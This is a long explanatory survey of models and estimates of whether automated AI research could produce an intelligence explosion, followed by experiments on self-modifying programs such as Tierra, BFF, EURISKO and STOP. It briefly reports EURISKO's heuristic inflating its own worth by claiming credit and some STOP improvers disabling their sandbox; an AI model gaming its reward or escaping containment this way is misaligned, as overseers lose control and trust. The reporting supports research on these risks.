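Economic models measure software by how much research it can do on a given stock of chips, so they don't need a definition of intelligence. Forethought counts an improvement as one doubling of software if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would, whether it makes AI systems run on less compute or think better.

It illustrates the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. Now suppose each doubling takes only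 one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

The general version needs only one equation. Let A be the level of software and E the research effort at a given moment. The growth rate of software is

(dA/dt) ÷ A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The left side is the proportional rate of improvement, such as 10 percent a month, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, software that is twice as good is twice as hard to improve by another 10 percent. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

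When AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, effort is proportional to the level of software, so E = cA, where c depends on the stock of chips. Putting this into the equation gives

(dA/dt) ÷ A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

The last exponent determines whether growth speeds up. As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. If they are equal, software grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

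The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so acceleration requires r to be above 1. This matches the earlier definition of r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If human researchers do the work and their number grows at a constant rate, software can also grow at a constant rate only if the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. This happens when software grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past growth in software and research effort, before AI has automated anything.

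Under the equation, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 1, λ equals r, and the doubling time is multiplied by 2^(1 − r) each time. The table shows the doubling times if the first is six months.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
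| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.83 | 6.8 months | 17.3 months | 108 months |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold. At r = 1.2 this takes about three years, and the equation goes to infinity after 46 months. At r = 0.83 it takes nine years, and each further doubling takes longer than the last. A small change in r around 1 therefore has a large effect in the long run, although the second doubling takes five to seven months in every case.

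The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but doesn't by itself determine how quickly. Forethought's illustrations correspond to setting λ, rather than β, equal to 1. With λ = 1 and the same first doubling time, ten doublings would take about 38 months at r = 1.2 and 123 months at r = 0.83.

Progress that slows down can still be fast for a while. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. That might be comparable to a year of today's progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined, but it would come when AI could already do all the research.

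People's reactions could produce something similar to the case of r exactly equal to 1, even though that case looks like a mathematical curiosity. Forethought compares this to the Covid pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell. Governments might likewise impose barriers to AI progress when it seemed too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow.

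In reality r would not stay constant. It must eventually fall to zero, because no amount of research can improve the software beyond its physical limit. Any acceleration would end when r dropped below 1, and progress would then slow. The earlier AI takes over the research, the more room for improvement is likely to be left.

### When research also needs experiments

So far research effort has meant only thinking. AI researchers also train and test models, which takes compute, and on fixed hardware a company can't buy more of it. Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a formula that has a "constant elasticity of substitution". If the inputs have equal shares, it is

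F = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and F is the effective research effort, which replaces E. Both inputs start at 1, so F does too. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and the further ρ falls below zero, the more a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute.

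If ρ is −0.4 and compute stays the same, ten times as much labour raises research effort by a factor of only 2.4, and a thousand times as much raises it by a factor of 4.9. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and F approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or about 5.7, so adding AI labour alone would speed up research at most about sixfold.

This cap is very sensitive to ρ.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ) | Greatest possible speed-up |
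|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0 or more | 1 or more | No cap |

Any of these values is plausible on present evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of how easily research labour can substitute for research compute range from not at all to easily. Even a good estimate might not help much, because it would describe companies that had added people and chips together, while an explosion would multiply the labour a thousandfold with the same chips.

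Any cap would eventually stop the acceleration. If β and λ both equal 1 and the cap is 5.7, then once software is 5.7 times better, ideas are 5.7 times harder to find, so progress can be no faster than it was at the start. After that it keeps slowing. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is correct in this model, because one input that cannot grow is enough to prevent a lasting explosion, however large r is.

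The usual reply is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments, because each experiment takes less compute. Forethought points out that if researchers learned to train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. If every doubling of software also doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run, both inputs grow in step with A. Research effort then does too, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

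The condition is stricter if the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than this. If the number of experiments grows as A^φ, with φ between 0 and 1, and ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits effort in the long run. Effort then also grows as A^φ, and progress accelerates only if φ × r is above 1. At r = 1.2, for example, φ would have to be above 0.83.

The value of φ depends on how large the experiments have to be. Companies tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to match old ones with less compute. If researchers have to test new ideas on models close to the size of the latest one, experiments grow as fast as efficiency does, and the same chips can run no more of them than before. In that case φ is close to zero.

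Forethought gives several reasons to think small experiments will often be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could choose more informative experiments, remove bugs before starting them and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts or the software tools around a model.

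It also acknowledges a problem with projecting past progress forward. While computing power was growing, each new scale of hardware gave researchers easy discoveries in the form of algorithms that only work at that scale. On fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching where others had already found the easy discoveries, so returns might fall much faster than they have in the past.

Training time is a related obstacle. If every new generation of AI needs several months of training, doublings can't shrink to a few days. But a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a thirtyfold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as developers can keep giving up some capability for speed.

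### How much research can happen at once

The standard equation has another weakness, even if compute is plentiful. It treats λ as constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a hundred or a hundred billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

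AI research also has steps that must happen in order. A training run includes calculations that depend on earlier results, and more chips allow more runs at once without making each run shorter. A million AI researchers would need a million useful things to do, and ways to learn from each other's results. Copies of one model are particularly likely to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

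At any given time, there is a limit to how much research effort people or AI systems can use productively. Better tools and better coordination can raise this limit. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, r above 1 still leads to an explosion, as in the standard result. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

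Trammell still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, partly because AI systems can share code, records and even identical memories far more easily than people can. But nobody has measured how quickly the limit would rise. One possible experiment is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, and see when adding more agents stops helping. Until someone does this, an estimate of r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed hardware in this model.

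### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

In all of these models, many weak researchers can be equivalent to one strong one. Tadepalli considers this absurd for AI research. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model keeps the equation for software progress but replaces total effort with a large set of research tasks. AI can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest. Better technology increases both efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of work on one reduces the value of work on the others.

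If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. How much they limit research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, total research cannot exceed what the human researchers could do alone, divided by the square of the share of tasks that only they can do. When AI can do half the tasks, research can grow at most fourfold, even with unlimited AI labour and all the researchers working on the tasks that AI can't do. At 90 percent the limit is a hundredfold, and at 99 percent it is ten thousandfold. The limit rises only if AI keeps learning new tasks.

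If only capability improves, the bottleneck is the amount of AI labour. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers and has enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of 1,000 more. Teaching the AI systems new tasks lets the company divide the work more sensibly, but the total can never exceed the work of 1,100 researchers, because the same compute is spread over more tasks. Efficiency gains are the only way to add researchers, so they play the role that population growth plays in ordinary models of economic growth.

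An explosion therefore needs two values to be above 1, one for each kind of improvement:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ [(1 − σ)β]

Here a 1 percent improvement in technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The efficiency condition is the usual r > 1 condition, applied to the cost of running AI systems rather than training them. Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the smaller of the two values, however large the other is. Tadepalli finds that, on recent data, efficiency is more likely than automation to fall short.

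In the model, the share of research tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough not to hold up the rest. Forethought instead starts from the point at which AI can do everything.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result. It doesn't include compute for experiments, so the bottleneck discussed above might still prevent an explosion when both conditions hold. It also treats AI that is better than the best people at a task as only more efficient at that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this excludes an explosion driven by superhuman "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Ten thousand mediocre choices of research direction may not match one excellent choice, so the problem with the first-year students also arises within each task.

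### Feedback from the rest of the economy

Holding hardware fixed lets us study software on its own, but companies would keep buying and designing chips during an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of feedback that this adds. Advances in one field of research help the others, and a richer economy can pay for more research.

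A simple case shows why the first kind matters. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and research effort is proportional to the quality of software multiplied by the quality of chips. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.4 for chips, neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But improvements in each also speed up research on the other, so progress accelerates if the two values add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.1.

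In the larger model, growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the research in other sectors, and a singularity occurs within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over more tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli sets a similar condition for capability.

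Such an explosion could happen even if r for software alone turned out to be below 1, though it would not be a software singularity in Davidson's narrower sense. But it would also depend on factories, power stations and investors, so governments would have more ways to slow it down than if the whole process ran on chips a company already owned.

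## What past software progress says about the returns to research

To estimate r, the returns to research effort, researchers divide the number of times software efficiency doubled in a field by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period. If a program becomes eight times as efficient while the number of people working on it quadruples, efficiency has doubled three times and effort twice, so r is 1.5. Both efficiency and research effort are hard to measure.

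### Chess engines and other software

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Developers propose changes to it, and a public testing system plays games to test whether each change makes the program stronger. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests, and output by the gain in playing strength from each update. Stockfish also plays better with more computing time, so Epoch AI could convert each gain into the extra time that would have had the same effect. Updates that help as much as doubling the computing time count as one doubling of software.

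This gave an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If AI research were like chess programming, self-improvement on fixed hardware would slow down. But the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so it doesn't rule out acceleration.

Epoch AI also studied four fields with much less data: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints) and SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In each field it had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and it measured effort by the number of authors publishing relevant work. It started with a wide range of possible values for r and updated that range on a single data point. All four medians were above 1, but none significantly, and Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish.

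| Field | Central estimate of r | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Computing time for a given playing strength |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Running time |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Computation needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of experience needed for training |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | Running time |
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Productivity |

For the US economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at 0.32, and Epoch AI found a median of 0.25 when it repeated their analysis. Returns to software research therefore seem unusually high. However, the threshold of 1 is exact only when r is calculated from the compute needed to run AI, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. The figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning are based on the compute needed for training.

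For Forethought, Eth and Davidson made a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became about 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. But nearly half of the families hardly improved, and about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. Because the method uses the same 7 percent for every family, it would give those families an r from about 0 to more than 10.

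### From efficiency data to an r for AI

AI software has improved quickly by the usual measures. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency doubled every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. The price of running a language model of a given quality halved even faster, about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but partly because chips became cheaper and profit margins fell. Eth and Davidson settled on an efficiency doubling time of six months for both training and running models.

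To get from these rates to r, they started with the estimates for individual fields and raised them. Better prompts, fine-tuning and software tools multiply the gains from better training, perhaps by up to two. New abilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, might add another factor of up to two. These adjustments gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing compute for experiments and AI researchers on fixed hardware would not. Whether the estimates clearly point to an explosion or leave the question open therefore depends mostly on adjustments that nobody has measured well.

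Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three subfields of AI from publication records. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, which is the only interval entirely above 1.

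Chan and colleagues calculate what such values would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. They average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

That speed depends on a λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic and think the data determine the ratio r better than they determine either exponent. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

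### How large a speed-up would be

The size of an explosion depends on how long r stays above 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They chose a starting value for r by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
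| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and software tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final value. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assumed this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. One of their sources was a survey of five AI researchers.

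They also had to guess how far software could improve. They estimated that the first fully automated researchers would take a hundred to a million times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn. They multiplied this by another ten thousand to ten billion to allow for improvements on the brain, such as better teaching material and learning rules that biology can't implement. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at this limit.

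In about 60 percent of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years did. A year of progress here means a recent year's combined gains from software and compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

The more modest result is less sensitive to r. At the median initial speed-up, a year of research would produce eight years' worth of software progress, or four years of AI progress, without further acceleration, so progress would only have to avoid slowing down too much. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require either a much larger initial jump or a long period with r above 1. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers.

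### Whether more labour can make up for fixed compute

In the simulation, fixed compute lowers r only from 4 to 3. Ho and Whitfill make a much larger correction. They assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its share of research spending. They estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of that spending at OpenAI and labour the other third. If only labour grows, r is therefore a third of its usual value. This lowers the estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the other estimates fall even lower.

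Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of 1. They justify the smaller correction by arguing that companies have used their growing compute to train larger models, so the number of full-scale experiments they can run hasn't grown. If that is right, additional experiments contributed less to past software progress than the spending figures suggest. If Davidson and Houlden had cut r to a third of its value at that step, their final estimate would have been about 0.5.

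In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can easily replace researchers.

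When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, abundant AI labour could largely make up for fixed hardware. They also tried counting the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages because the models kept growing. This measure gave an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

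Both results rest on weak data. The employee counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it to 0.89, which is low enough for fixed compute to cap research effort.

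### A calibration with two kinds of returns

Tadepalli requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to be above 1, and estimated each from recent AI data. For efficiency, he combined four estimates of how quickly the computation AI needs to reach a fixed standard is falling, giving half the weight to one based on the prices of running open-weight models. On average, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these rates on a logarithmic scale is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

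Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli used the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days, and he attributed 46 percent of this growth to software. He then estimated how people divide their working time between short and long tasks, and concluded that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

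This gave capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The median in his simulations was lower, at 2.01, because some of his preferred inputs were well above the middle of the ranges he considered plausible. The estimate of how work is divided relies on 15 tasks longer than four hours, so it could easily be wrong. But faster growth in capability would have little effect on the overall result, because efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of simulations.

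Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it only describes how often the condition holds across the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing that the measurement of efficiency progress matters most. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest.

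Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether AI already helps its developers enough for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that for progress to accelerate this way, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, and they think it is rising. This suggests that AI doesn't yet help enough for progress to accelerate on its own. It doesn't contradict an r above 1, because r describes what would happen once AI does all the research.

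### Weaknesses that the estimates share

The number of authors in a field or employees at a company is a poor measure of research effort, because both groups build on work done elsewhere. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision, and companies use academic research. The true r is higher than the estimate if the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, and lower if it grew faster.

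The choice can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grew by only about 23 percent a year. Using that figure instead of staff growth at the leading companies would put his efficiency returns above 4.

Compute has grown along with the number of researchers, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to software progress. Some improvements only pay off at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. Excluding gains that depend on scale, they found only a 2.6-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 percent a year. Tadepalli includes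 this result among his four estimates of efficiency progress, and using it alone would put his efficiency returns at about 0.1.

This doesn't mean that r is 0.1, because innovations that need large scale would still be useful to a company that already had many chips. But an estimate from years of rapid hardware growth may credit researchers with gains that wouldn't have happened without the hardware. Epoch AI gives the same problem as a reason not to treat its results as strong evidence for a software singularity.

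Most estimates also use a single average rate for several years, so they can't show whether returns were already falling. All of them extend an equation far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested it. Chan and colleagues note that those tests used growth of a few percent a year, whereas an explosion could multiply research labour many times over within months.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

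Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the same historical data will add little, and they propose experiments in which researchers control the inputs.

Historical comparisons usually change the training data and the algorithm together, so they don't show how much software progress came from better data. Researchers could measure this by training models with old and new algorithms on the same data, and then with the same algorithm on old and new data. If most of the gains came from data, an explosion driven by better algorithms would be less likely, although AI systems might also learn to produce better data.

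Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Companies with more compute usually also have more staff and money, and random assignment would keep those differences from skewing the comparison. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, a shortage of chips would be a weaker obstacle than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies.

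Researchers could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in much larger ones. If small runs reliably identified the best ideas, AI researchers could do most of their work without adding hardware. But testing this at the largest scale would take as much compute as training one of the most advanced models, and few organisations can afford that.

AI companies could help improve these estimates without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of compute, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Those figures would replace several guesses in the present estimates, but the companies' compute and staff would still be growing together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure.

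## Laboratory experiments on programs that improve without human edits

The historical estimates of r describe software that people improved, but researchers have also built programs that change without human edits. In some experiments, programs copy themselves with occasional errors, and the versions that spread fastest displace the others. In others, a program rewrites its own code or tools and keeps the changes that do well on a test. Either kind may produce better programs, but the improvement is recursive only if later versions are also better at making improvements.

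### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) described a simulated computer called Tierra. Its memory, the "soup", could hold 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", which only copied itself.

1. A program measures its own length, reserves a block of free memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time.
2. The simulator gives the copy a processor of its own, so it starts copying itself too.
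3. Now and then the simulator changes an instruction at random or makes one work slightly wrongly.
4. When the memory fills up, the simulator deletes programs, mostly the oldest.

Tierra has no score or goal. Programs that copy themselves quickly simply leave more copies.

Ray had to design a new machine language for Tierra because ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost none of the possible programs work, so a random change nearly always breaks a program. Tierra's language had only 32 instructions, and its programs located code in memory by searching for short patterns of instructions instead of using exact addresses. As a result, programs often still worked after a change.

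Ray had not planned any of the programs that evolved. Shorter ones soon appeared, and according to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Parasites also appeared, typically with 45 instructions and no copying code. A parasite searched for the pattern that marked the start of the copying code, found it in a neighbour, and ran that code to copy itself. Programs that were immune to parasites then evolved, followed by "hyper-parasites" that took over the parasites' processor time.

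However, the programs did not keep getting more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured complexity by estimating how many of a program's instructions affected its behaviour towards other programs. The ancestor, which had 80 instructions, scored about 70. Over a run of six billion instructions, some programs grew to more than 500 instructions, but most of the added code did nothing. One program from a little after the middle of the run had 397 instructions and scored only 34. Standish's later paper, *Evolution in the Multiverse*, describes the trend as, if anything, towards greater simplicity. The run was not especially long, so a slow increase in complexity could have escaped notice.

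The usual explanation is that Tierra's programs quickly adapted to a simple environment and then had nothing left to adapt to. They could copy themselves and pass on changes, like von Neumann's automata, but that was not enough to make them more complex.

Ray also used a simulated computer for safety. He worried that programs evolving in real machine code could turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to remove because they kept changing. On the real computer, Tierra's programs were only data. Brittleness also gives ordinary computers some protection against random changes, but much less against changes made by a human or AI that understands the code.

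### Avida

Avida, a later system based on Tierra, gave programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used it in 2003 to study how complex abilities evolve. They started with a program that could only copy itself and rewarded nine operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, compares two binary numbers and marks the positions where they match.

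EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. Programs needed the additional rewards because the simpler operations supplied parts that evolution could combine into EQU. A 2007 editorial on artificial life, *Evolution of Complexity*, also describes gradual evolution in Avida leading to the sudden appearance of complex features.

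Avida's programs therefore did become more complex, but people had chosen the operations and their rewards. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* criticizes the system for this. Avida's programs don't interact directly, so their evolution would stagnate without a task from outside. Once a population has evolved to perform every rewarded operation, there is little selection pressure for more complexity. The mutations also stayed random, so the evolved programs were no better than the ancestor at choosing what to change.

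### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a human-written program that could copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes instead. Its main system, BFF, holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language that treats only ten of the 256 possible byte values as instructions. In each round, or "epoch", the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one longer program, runs it, and splits it again. Code and data share the same space, so either half can overwrite the other. As in Tierra, the system does not score the programs.

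In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected this by compressing the whole soup of programs, since a soup full of copies compresses to a much smaller size than a random one. In one run, they labeled every byte and traced each label back to its origin to find out how the first copier arose.

The copiers were rarely present at the start. Only three of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 epochs, compared with 22 percent of runs when the researchers added a working copier by hand. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation as with it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most copiers arose because programs modified themselves and one another.

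*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the same researchers, changes this conclusion. The team built a test that can detect a single copier before it spreads. The test runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five rounds to measure how much of the original survives. The team used it to compare BFF with generating programs at random.

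| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Pairs of programs run together in BFF | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, as common as those BFF writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Random generation was therefore faster once people had chosen a suitable mixture of bytes. The choice mattered even more when Knierim and colleagues changed only 1 or 2 percent of the bytes at a time, about as many as BFF does. This method took hundreds of millions of programs when all byte values were equally likely, but a million or fewer with the best mixture. Interaction was still necessary for a takeover, because a program can overwrite others only if it runs together with them.

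Copiers don't arise this easily in every language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. No copier arose on its own in billions of executions, although a handwritten one quickly took over once introduced. They also simulated the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, with 16-byte programs. Copiers arose there, and later ones that used the processor's instructions for copying blocks of memory often replaced them.

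Self-copying software can appear without anyone writing it if short copiers are possible and a computer keeps running random code that can overwrite its neighbours, which ordinary computers don't do. The Z80 copiers did get better at copying, but in BFF each program stays at 64 bytes, which limits how complex a single program can become. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such systems could produce.

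### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to make a program improve its own methods. His first attempt, AM, explored mathematics in the 1970s using rules of thumb, or heuristics, such as looking at extreme cases. It rediscovered prime numbers but then stopped finding interesting concepts. Lenat thought its fixed heuristics no longer suited the concepts it had reached.

EURISKO, the successor, stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could modify another. Each heuristic had a numerical "worth", which rose when the heuristic contributed to something useful. EURISKO's best-known success was in *Traveller*, a science fiction game in which players design fleets of warships within a budget. Lenat entered its fleets in the national tournament in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. But he had regularly removed the bad ideas from its results,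 and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit.

One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever other heuristics made valuable discoveries. Since the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, they could also have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually made a small part of the program that the rest could not modify.

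EURISKO stalled for a reason similar to the one that led Ray to design a new language. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that AM had worked because its mathematical concepts were very short programs, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took much more code, and a small change to one usually produced nonsense. Lenat reduced the problem by dividing each heuristic into many labelled parts, but a person had to design that format. EURISKO found some useful new heuristics, but they did not lead to a lasting series of better ones. Lenat came to believe that such programs knew too little about the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

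### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Large language models made self-modification much easier because they are trained on a huge amount of human code, so the changes they generate often work. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues used a language model this way in the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. They began with a short program, the "improver", which prompts a language model for several better versions of a given piece of code and returns the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs.

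With GPT-4, the later improvers were better than the first, including on tasks not used in the process. Some used search methods the model had proposed, such as developing several promising versions in parallel. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse on average. A self-improving loop may therefore need a fairly capable model to work.

STOP is a clear but small case of a program that became better at improving programs, including itself. The language model never changed, and people chose the tasks and scoring methods. Well under 1 percent of the proposed improvers turned off the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to limit what their code could do.

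### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests. Their system improves a coding agent, which is a language model together with software that lets it read, write and run code. It keeps an archive of agents, starting with one that has just two tools, and repeats these steps:

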